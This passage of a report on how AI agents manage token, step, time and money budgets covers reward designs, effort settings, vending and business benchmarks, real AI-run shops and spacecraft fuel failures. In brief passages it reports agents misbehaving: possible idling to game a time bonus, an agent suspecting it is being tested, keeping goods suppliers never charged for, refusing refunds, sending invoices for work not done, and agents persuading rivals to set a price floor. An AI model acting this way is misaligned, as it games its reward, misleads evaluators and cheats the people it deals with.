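The remaining explanations are hard to separate because the token and time studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Lin and colleagues also showed the model part of a finished run and asked about the rest, while AgentTime asked for a forecast before the work began. None of these studies had one agent forecast both the tokens and the minutes for the same run. A useful test would be to tell the agent its true generation speed. If wrong assumptions about speed cause the overestimates, correcting them should remove the overestimates, and an agent that still expected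 to write too few tokens would start to underestimate the time. If its forecasts stayed high, it would more likely be basing them on how long people take.

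## Training experiments: teaching a model to stay within a budget

Besides showing a model its remaining balance, developers can train it to keep to a limit by rewarding runs that stay within the limit or penalising runs that exceed it. They first did this to limit the length of a single answer, because models that reason in writing before they answer can write far more than a question needs.

### From one answer to many turns

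These methods mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. DAPO, a method for training models on mathematics, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts a penalty if the answer is too long. Lamb and colleagues describe the penalty as zero up to a threshold, then rising linearly to 1 at a fixed maximum length. With a threshold of 16,000 tokens and a maximum of 20,000, an answer of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.5. L1 trained models to follow a token budget, and BudgetThinker inserted special tokens into the text to show how much of the budget remained.

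Software can also cut the reasoning off at a set limit. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reaches its limit, the software inserts an instruction to answer. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Alibaba did not explicitly train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning; the ability emerged after training on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model's performance in mathematics, coding and science improves smoothly as the limit rises.

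An agent has a harder problem, because it must divide one budget among an unknown number of answers. A limit on each answer does not limit the total for the task. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with a maximum of either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model typically used about 400 per turn under both settings, so neither limit had much effect. With the 4,000-token limit, it typically used 18,600 thinking tokens in total on its first program, more than four times the limit for a single request.

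### The Apple and Oxford experiment

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether an agent can learn to divide a budget among its turns. They trained two small models, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent handles a person's digital errands by writing Python code that calls app functions. Its budget limits steps (one block of code each), calls to the apps, or the tokens it generates. In BabyAI, the agent moves through a grid of rooms and sees only a small area in front of it. It has a budget of turns and can make several moves in one turn, but it sees nothing new until all of them are finished.

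The experimenters trained a separate agent for each environment and resource, and varied the size of the budget from run to run. For AppWorld, they first trained an agent on task success alone and recorded how many steps each run took. They then set six budgets, from the 1st to the 90th percentile of those step counts. For the larger model, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps, so only about 1% of the first agent's runs had stayed within the tightest one.

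The agent saw its balance at every turn and also received advice suited to the resource, such as putting independent calls into one block of code to save steps. An agent that exceeded its budget could usually keep working, and the display then showed how far over it was.

### Eleven rewards

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, ten of which depend on the budget. In the table, R is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. c is the run's cost divided by its budget, so a run that uses 110% of its budget has c = 1.1. The overspend x is c − 1, or zero if the run stayed within budget. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and Λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. The names in brackets come from the paper.

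| Objective | Reward | Success at 110% | Failure at 90% | Failure at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only (GRPO-Std) | R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off (Trunc) | R, but the run stops at c = 1 | 0 (stopped) | 0 | 0 (stopped) |
| Zero for overspending (Gate) | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one for overspending (Gate-Neg) | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear charge on all spending (Linear-Cost) | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
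| Sigmoid charge on all spending (Sigmoid) | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Linear penalty on overspend (Linear-Mag) | R − ½ min(1, x) | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Sigmoid penalty on overspend (Sigmoid-Gate) | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Exponential decay (Exp-Mag) | R × e⁻²ˣ | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned price (Rate) | R, minus Λ if c > 1 | 1 − Λ | 0 | −Λ |
| Learned price plus linear penalty (Dual) | R − ½ min(1, x), minus Λ if c > 1 | 0.95 − Λ | 0 | −0.05 − Λ |

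A run's reward affects learning only through comparison with the rewards of other runs. The training method runs the same task with the same budget eight times and subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. Actions from runs above the average become more likely, and actions from runs below it become less likely.

Suppose a group has two runs, a success at 110% of the budget and a failure at 90%. Under plain task reward the average is 0.5, so relative to that average the success scores +0.5 and the failure −0.5, and the agent learns to finish the job even if that means overspending. Under the zero rule both runs equal the average, so the agent learns nothing. Under the minus-one rule the success scores −0.5 and the failure +0.5, so the agent learns that stopping short is better than finishing over budget. The minus-one rule is the only one of the eleven objectives that ranks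 the failure above the success.

An agent near its limit should act differently under the zero and minus-one rules. Suppose it can stop now and fail, or continue with a 40% chance of finishing within budget and a 60% chance of overspending. Under the zero rule, continuing has an expected reward of 0.4, and stopping earns 0. Under the minus-one rule, continuing has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent should stop. In a choice like this, an agent under the minus-one rule should continue only if its chance of finishing within budget is above 50%.

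The learned price applies the multiplier from constrained decision theory. Each budget size has its own price, which starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of the runs at that budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. If 55% of the larger model's runs at some budget overspent, the price would rise by 0.03 per update. Training had 120 updates, which gives the price time to reach its ceiling of 1 when it is the only penalty, or 0.5 when it is combined with the linear penalty. The ceiling ensures that a success that overspends never earns less than a failure within the budget, but it also means that overspending can stay above 5% even after the price reaches its maximum.

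A price alone also gives the agent no guidance when all eight runs fail and overspend, because each run loses the same amount and subtracting the average leaves zero. The zero and minus-one rules have the same problem. It is most likely early in training on tight budgets, when the agent most needs guidance. The linear penalty still separates a failure at 120% of the budget, which loses 0.1, from one at 180%, which loses 0.4. Lamb and colleagues therefore combined it with the learned price.

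### What training changed

The untrained models did poorly even though they had the display and the advice. With a limit of 36 steps in AppWorld, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Under token limits, the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs.

Much of that could be due to a lack of skill at the tasks, so the fairer comparison is with the agent trained on task success alone. That agent had the same display and advice and did better than the untrained models, but it still often went over budget. Agents trained with the stronger budget-based rewards beat it on both within-budget success and compliance, in both environments and for every resource, though no agent complied perfectly throughout.

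At each budget, Lamb and colleagues identified which of the ten budget-based rewards gave the highest within-budget success and measured how far each of the others fell below it. The table gives the average shortfall over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

| Objective | Budgets at which it came within 2 points of the best | Average gap to the best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus linear penalty | 38.8% | 2.92 |
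| Zero for overspending | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear charge on all spending | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid penalty on overspend | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid charge on all spending | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exponential decay | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Minus one for overspending | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Learned price | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Cut-off | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty on overspend | 6.5% | 14.01 |

The order of the first six means little, because they lie within 1.4 points of one another and each result comes from a single training run. When the experimenters repeated two of the objectives with different random seeds, the three linear-penalty runs differed by about ten points at medium budgets, and the sigmoid-penalty runs by a few points. The simple zero rule did about as well as the more elaborate objectives.

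The linear penalty probably didn't come last by chance, since the sigmoid penalty generally stayed ahead of it across the seeds. A likely reason is that the linear penalty is too lenient. A success at twice the budget still earns 0.5, compared with 0.24 under the sigmoid penalty and 0.14 under exponential decay.

The cut-off did worse than the zero rule, although both reward only successes within the budget. The cut-off ends the run at the limit, so the agent gets no training on what it would have done next. Under the zero rule, the run continues, and whenever another run in the group succeeds within the budget, training makes the overspending run's actions less likely. Staying within the budget during training with a cut-off also doesn't show that the agent has learned to stop, because the harness enforces the limit. The cut-off does make training faster, because there are no extra steps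 to generate.

The minus-one rule generally produced the highest compliance, but it lowered success by about 2.7 points more than the zero rule did. Overruns under both rules were comparatively small, even though neither rule penalizes larger overruns more heavily. An operator who cuts off every run at the limit would therefore do better with the zero rule, while one who relies on a soft limit may prefer the minus-one rule.

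The agents trained with budget-based rewards also generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger, particularly on hard tasks. Their use of app calls depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the budget. The agent trained on task success alone used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt set.

Part of the saving in steps came from making more calls in each step. With a limit of 10 steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step, and with a limit of 32 they made about 1.5 to 1.6. The agent trained on task success alone made only about one call per step, fewer than the untrained model, so ordinary training seems to have removed a habit of combining calls. In one BabyAI run with a limit of seven turns, the agent put the seven moves to a second door into a single turn and finished in four. In an AppWorld run with two steps left,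 the agent put several deletions into one block. This saves steps but gives the agent fewer chances to check the result of one deletion before making the next.

### New budgets and new tasks

On AppWorld, the benefits extended to budgets not seen in training. The larger model trained with limits of 10 to 29 steps and did well in tests with limits of 4 to 36. The token budgets tested stayed within the training range, and the BabyAI tests included no unseen budgets.

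The experimenters also tested the agents on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and on 3,116 tasks from ASTRA, a separate benchmark in which an assistant handles email, calendars and contacts. Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards generally kept their advantage in both success and compliance. The ASTRA limits ranged from 2 to 14 steps, mostly lower than any used in training, so the agents had to adapt to tighter budgets as well as different tasks.

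Forecasting skill transferred much less well in BAGEN. One possible reason for the difference is that Lamb and colleagues made ASTRA resemble the training environment, with the same Python interface and nearly the same instructions, and tested only step limits. An agent that had learned to pack calls into blocks of code could do the same there. Whether it would also economise with a different kind of tool is still unknown.

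### Training for a deadline

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on time limits instead of token or step limits. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a million written solutions and on recorded play from text adventure games. A larger model had written the solutions under various time limits, with a timer it could call. Then, during reinforcement learning, they multiplied Qwen3-8B's generation time by different factors to simulate faster and slower hardware, so the model couldn't simply memorise its own speed.

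An answer after the deadline earns nothing. A wrong answer on time earns a fixed reward, and a correct one earns that plus a reward for accuracy and a bonus for using the time. The bonus is proportional to

sin(π/2 × t/T)

where t is the time taken and T is the limit. It reaches 71% of its maximum at half the time and 99% at nine-tenths, so the agent gains very little by cutting things finer than that.

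Unlike the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested, this one gives an agent more for using more of its budget, and it doesn't distinguish work from waiting. A model that has the right answer after a quarter of the time gets 38% of the bonus if it submits at once and 99% if it sits idle until nine-tenths of the time has gone. Some of GPT-6 Astra's runs in AgentTime ended with a command that only waits, so it is plausible that a model would idle to get the larger bonus.

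Ma and colleagues measured how long each question took without a time limit, then allowed three-quarters of that time. The table shows the share of answers that met this limit in competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH).

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.7% | 48% | 56% |
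| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with deadlines | 53.3% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning with deadlines added 6.7 points on AIME, which is only two questions if the set had the usual 30, and nothing on MATH. Its clearer benefit was that it preserved what the model had learned from fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning for accuracy alone undid much of it. The share of questions answered correctly and on time rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME, from 20% to 36% on GPQA and from 42% to 52% on MATH. Nearly half of the trained model's answers were still late.

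The model also learned to reason more when it had more time, while the untrained Qwen models hardly changed how much they reasoned. Its scores in adventure games rose sharply too, from 2.3 to 27.5 in *Zork I*. But all four test games were among the 16 training games, so the model may have learned the games rather than how to manage its time.

Ma and colleagues also showed that the best model for a deadline depends on how quickly the tools respond. In one game with instant responses and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, every model got a similar number of turns and the largest did best.

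### Effort levels in current models

Most developers let users choose how much a model thinks, but usually by setting a level of effort rather than an amount. The fullest public account of training a model to stay within a budget concerns *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Raschka, Moonshot estimated a token budget for each problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer within the budget earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and any answer over the budget earned −1. Lamb and colleagues took this minus-one rule from Kimi K3. Moonshot used different rewards for agent tasks.

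Moonshot first trained a maximum-effort version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget for the high- and low-effort versions. It did this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then merged the nine resulting specialist models by distillation. In this kind of distillation, the combined model writes its own answers and the specialists supply the training signal. *ORBIT* (2026), which applies a similar method to reasoning at several lengths, explains that distillation is appealing because it gives a signal for every token, rather than one for a whole answer as reinforcement learning does.

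Users of Kimi K3 set reasoning effort to low, high or max, and Moonshot AI's *use reasoning effort* lists max as the default. They don't see the budgets used in training or specify a number of tokens. By contrast, Lamb and colleagues' agents learned to respond to whatever number the prompt contained.

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort value between 0 and 1. Raschka explains that training penalized each token more heavily when the requested effort was low. In terms of constrained decision theory, the user of such a model sets the penalty per token, and the number of tokens the model uses then depends on the task.

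DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has an effort scale up to 100. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, settings of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of 100 while using well under half the tokens. The software writes the setting into the prompt on the first turn only, and the setting is not linked to the hard limit on output. A request with a small limit and the default effort of 50 can therefore use all its tokens on reasoning and return an empty answer. To teach Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer when its reasoning is cut off, NVIDIA trained it on recorded reasoning that was shortened at random points and paired with the original final answers.

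OpenAI has not published how it trains its models to follow effort settings. Its open gpt-oss models take the effort level from a line in the system prompt, and Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 models work similarly. Anthropic's task budgets give the model a stated number of tokens and a running countdown, which is closer to the Apple and Oxford experiment.

### Giving up early, and other objections

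A penalty for overspending can teach an agent to abandon tasks it could have finished. Under the minus-one rule, abandoning a task is the better choice whenever the agent is more likely to overspend than to finish in time. Lamb and colleagues suggest that hesitation near the limit explains why the agent trained under this rule succeeds less often. Training can also collapse, as when BAGEN's forecaster learned to answer "impossible" every time.

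Subtracting the published rate of within-budget success from the published compliance rate gives the share of runs that ended within the budget without completing the task. If a new reward raises compliance without changing within-budget success, the entire increase consists of such failures. We don't know how many of these runs ended prematurely, because Lamb and colleagues did not make agents continue after they stopped.

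Moonshot tried to avoid the problem in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. Its training alternated between phases with and without a token budget, and the budget applied to a problem only once the model could solve it often enough. Raschka reports that this cut the number of tokens generated by 25 to 30% with little change in test scores. The method teaches a model to use fewer tokens on problems it can already solve, so it may not help when the budget is too small for the task and the agent has to decide whether to continue.

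The size of the models is another reason for caution. The two Qwen3.5 models did poorly with a display until they were trained, whereas Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved greatly with Liu and colleagues' tracker alone, so training might add less to a stronger model. Kimi K3 shows that the minus-one rule works for training a very large model, but we can't tell from its effort levels how often it would keep to a stated budget.

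A more basic limitation is that each agent in the Apple and Oxford experiment managed only one resource. Under a limit on steps, thinking tokens and extra calls did not count against the budget, and the agents responded by making more calls per step. That is sensible if only steps matter, but it may not lower the bill for an operator who pays for tokens and calls. The budgets also stayed fixed throughout a run, and every action used up a known amount as soon as it was over. Lamb and colleagues leave three problems to future work: balancing several resources at once, adapting to budgets that change partway through, and managing resources such as money, where the amount an action uses can vary unpredictably.

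## Long runs with money: simulated and real small businesses

The agents in the training experiments could only spend their budgets. An agent that runs a business can also earn money, but only if it first spends some on stock, staff or advertising. It therefore fails if it keeps all its money or wastes it, and it needs a reserve that lasts until its spending pays off. Researchers have tested agents on this in simulations of up to 500 days and in a few real shops.

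### The first Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent found wholesalers with a search engine, ordered by email and waited a few days for delivery. It told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

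Results varied widely between the five runs of each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended with $369. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844.

Most failed runs began when the agent ordered the machine stocked before the goods had arrived. It gave the order on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email, but the goods might not come until later that day. The second agent reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but the agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as theft. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a tool for checking its balance, but it wrote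 that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money.

Full context windows don't explain these failures. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context window filled up, and across the models, the day the window filled was almost unrelated to the day sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17).

Backlund and Petersson also varied the budget, using GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, the agent sold far fewer items. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to let days pass instead of working.

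### From one order to an empty account

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku's collapse began when it ordered $272.50 of goods, more than half its starting money. It checked its inventory before the goods arrived, found nothing, and did not check again. It concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing, and began emailing the supplier every day. In these emails it threatened legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and later with one second's.

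Meanwhile the agent sold nothing and kept paying the daily fee. Haiku correctly calculated that 77 days of fees came to $154. If it had no other expenses, it had $73.50 left, enough for 36 more days. It demanded $30,926.50 from the supplier and still did not check its inventory. The fees used up the rest of the account.

Haiku counted its fees accurately but lost the money because it believed its stock had never arrived. For most of the run, it could have recovered by checking storage and filling the machine. The score also understates the failure. None of Haiku's five runs ended with a net worth below $264, so this run scored at least that much despite its empty account, presumably because the goods in storage counted towards net worth.

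### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a year and scores only the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. The agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days.

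These were the top five models on the leaderboard in September 2026, with averages over five runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ±$1,604 |

A typical run by Opus 5 differed from the model's average by about a fifth if the margins are standard deviations, or by more than twice that if they are standard errors.

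Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results for three models, each run six times. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Grok 4.3 had averaged $35. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so even the best agents have much room to improve.

The score excludes what the provider charges to run the model. Running a simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, more than the agent's starting capital, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

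Spending too cautiously can also lower the balance. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the benchmark. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also suspected it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's paper, so its caution may not reflect how it would treat a real account.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with one another. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then gained an edge by charging $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin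 to undercut them.

### Companies with a payroll

A vending machine has low fixed costs, so an agent running one can survive for months without selling anything, but a company with employees can't. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) put each of 12 models in charge of a simulated startup with $200,000 and eight employees it could not fire. The company earned money only by finishing contracts on time, and each finished contract raised the pay of everyone who had worked on it. At the midpoints of the salary ranges, the initial payroll would be about $47,000 a month, so the starting money would last a little over four months without income.

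About a third of the clients were traps. Once the agent accepted their contracts, the work at least tripled, which made the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The agent had to identify these clients from its own failures, and it had to write down their names because it could see only the last 20 turns and its own notes.

The company went bankrupt in 14 of the 36 runs. He et al. attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to the trap clients. Agents also missed deadlines because they assigned unsuitable employees or took on too many contracts at once. Claude Opus 4.6, which kept detailed notes on clients, averaged $1.27 million and never went bankrupt.

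Every turn began with a display of the company's funds, payroll and estimated runway (the time until the money runs out), so even the agents that failed could see their balance. Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month left. With six days left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had always failed to complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time and a correct formula for checking deadlines, then accepted four contracts on the next turn without inspecting them. It averaged about seven at once, which divided its employees' time so thinly that many contracts ran late. Its notes still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. The prompt may have contributed to the overloading, because it told agents to run several contracts at once when possible.

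In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs a subscription-software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Money is harder to manage here because the agent pays for advertising and development immediately, but the income may arrive weeks later. Competitors improve, customers' preferences change, and the agent can't see directly how satisfied customers are. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

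Of the 48 runs by 16 models, 25 ended in bankruptcy. The table shows some of the models, with the final cash from each one's best run.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs | Final cash, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
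| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |

Three models never went bankrupt, but they lost most of their starting money even in their best runs. The three that made a profit each went bankrupt at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs failed at around day 190. All runs used the same random seed, so the difference probably came more from the agent's choices than from the market.

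A fixed program that did not use a language model finished with $15.76 million, more than any agent. It bought advertising for a few customer groups and adjusted its capacity to match recent use. Chen and colleagues had tried many settings for it in the simulator and reported the best, an advantage the agents did not have.

In CEO-Bench, the agent must also predict each week how much cash it will have four weeks later. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than three models that went bankrupt in every run. The comparison covers only five models, and good forecasting may simply be a sign of a more capable model. Late in its best run, Fable wrote a program to project its final balance under several rates of customer loss. The central estimate of $12.60 million was close to the actual $12.63 million, but Fable already had $12.59 million by then.

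### Real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs employees did the physical work for a fee. According to its prompt, the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money, and its sharpest loss came from metal cubes. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too. The agent bought a large number and quoted prices without checking its costs, so it sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. With that discount, a shop has to mark goods up by a third to break even. When a customer pointed out the problem, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then started offering them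 again within days. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for $15.

The agent had a tool for recording balances and projected cash flow. It lost the money through individual sales that each pleased a customer. Anthropic suggests that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so it isn't clear which change helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines with more than $14,000 in sales, though this doesn't show whether they made a profit. technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a summary of a post by Andon Labs, says that the best models could run a vending machine profitably by the end of 2025. But Slashdot's *A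 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls a machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock.

In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of rent and wages. The café's agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about a month it had spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Some of that spending went on setup, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*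 (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

Newer models have done no better at starting businesses from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. No business came close to running out of money, as the largest loss was $503, but 77 hours is a short time to earn back startup costs.

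These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which can be the larger expense. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 of their business money, while their model calls cost about $2,800.

### What a final balance leaves out

An agent's final balance depends on its bargaining, pricing and memory as well as how carefully it budgets, and dishonesty can raise it too. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and that Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices, but any payment would have improved the agent's result.

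An agent can also finish with a good balance after nearly going bankrupt. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent could spend its last dollar on stock, miss the fee for ten days, then sell the stock and finish the year with $10,000. It would score the same as an agent that had always kept a reserve, although a delivery one day later might have ended its run. An agent can also build up a large balance and then lose it. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in CEO-Bench. It lost almost all of that money whichever run it was, because the only run it completed ended with $33,000 and the other two ended in bankruptcy.

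Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 over three runs of YC-Bench, although it went bankrupt in two of them. The third must have ended with roughly $300,000, so the average is far from the result of any single run.

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists no lowest balances, missed payments or unsold stock, and its chart of money over time averages the five runs, which can hide one that nearly failed. In the original Vending-Bench paper, only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. It was not the run with the highest net worth, in which Sonnet kept ordering new goods instead of using those already in storage. Chen and colleagues plot the cash in every run and have released the agents' actions, so a reader can find the low points. The monthly balances plotted by He and colleagues can miss a low point between two readings.

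*AutoVend* (2026) also argues that it is hard to tell from final results why agents succeed or fail, and cites newer benchmarks that trace gains and losses to particular actions. Forecasts like those in CEO-Bench and BAGEN's warehouse simulation can't replace a record of the lowest balance, because an agent may predict a shortage and still spend enough to cause it.

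## Robots and spacecraft: batteries and propellant

Running low on power or fuel is more dangerous for a moving machine than running low on money is for a shop. A shop that misses a fee can still sell its stock the next day, but a drone that runs out of charge in the air falls. Engineers therefore usually program a reserve into the control software. The reserve can remain intact even when the mission fails, as it did on DART and Starliner, two spacecraft that used so much propellant on steering that they could no longer complete their missions.

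### DART's course corrections

In April 2005, NASA launched DART, a $110 million mission to find an older satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. The mission was planned to last 24 hours. After about 11 hours, DART hit MUBLCOM. It began its retirement routine 3 minutes and 49 seconds later, because its software had detected that the manoeuvring fuel, compressed nitrogen, had reached its lower limit. The routine was to move away, vent the remaining fuel and enter an orbit with a short lifetime.

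NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the wasted fuel to the navigation software. The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with sensor readings. If the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from a GPS receiver's readings. But the receiver's speed readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, so every restart introduced a new error.

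The software could have recovered if it had given the later sensor readings enough weight. A setting called the gain controlled that weight, and engineers had lowered it shortly before launch without testing the change properly. With the lower gain, the estimate drifted away from the readings until the software reset itself again. This cycle repeated about every three minutes, or roughly 200 times before the collision, and the thrusters kept firing in response to wrong data. Investigators found that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

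For DART, staying on course was a subgoal of testing a new close-range sensor, but the spacecraft met none of its 14 objectives for the close-range phase.

DART's software tracked its fuel but overestimated the rate of use, so about 30% of the fuel was still in the tank when the count reached the lower limit. Overestimating use is safer for a reserve than underestimating it. The error made little difference to the mission, because the investigators calculated that the remaining fuel would have lasted only minutes longer, not long enough to meet the objectives.

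The rule that stopped DART from using more fuel depended on how much was left and did not compare its use with the amount expected by that stage. Operators on the ground noticed the excess use when DART began its final approach from about 40 kilometres behind the satellite. They could not intervene because the designers had built DART to demonstrate autonomy and had given it no way to receive commands.

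DART also had a rule for avoiding collisions, but it relied on the faulty navigation data. When DART hit MUBLCOM, it was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving away. The fuel rule still worked because it used a separate count.

### Starliner's wrong clock

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and first flew it, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The rocket released the capsule just short of a stable orbit, and Starliner was supposed to fire its own engines 31 minutes after liftoff to complete the climb. Its software timed this burn with a clock set from the rocket's clock before launch. According to NASA, a coding error made Starliner read the rocket's clock before the final countdown had set the correct time. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened During Boeing's Starliner Mission to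 the ISS?* quotes a report that Starliner's clock was off by 11 hours.

As a result, the software behaved as if the burn were already under way. A spacecraft normally lets its orientation drift within a range, called a dead band, before it fires a thruster to correct it. The software narrows this band during an engine burn because the spacecraft has to point more precisely. If each correction is a pulse of fixed size, halving the band roughly doubles the number of pulses, because the spacecraft drifts across it in half the time. In a message quoted by NASASpaceflight (2019), Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, blamed the narrower bands for the extra fuel use.

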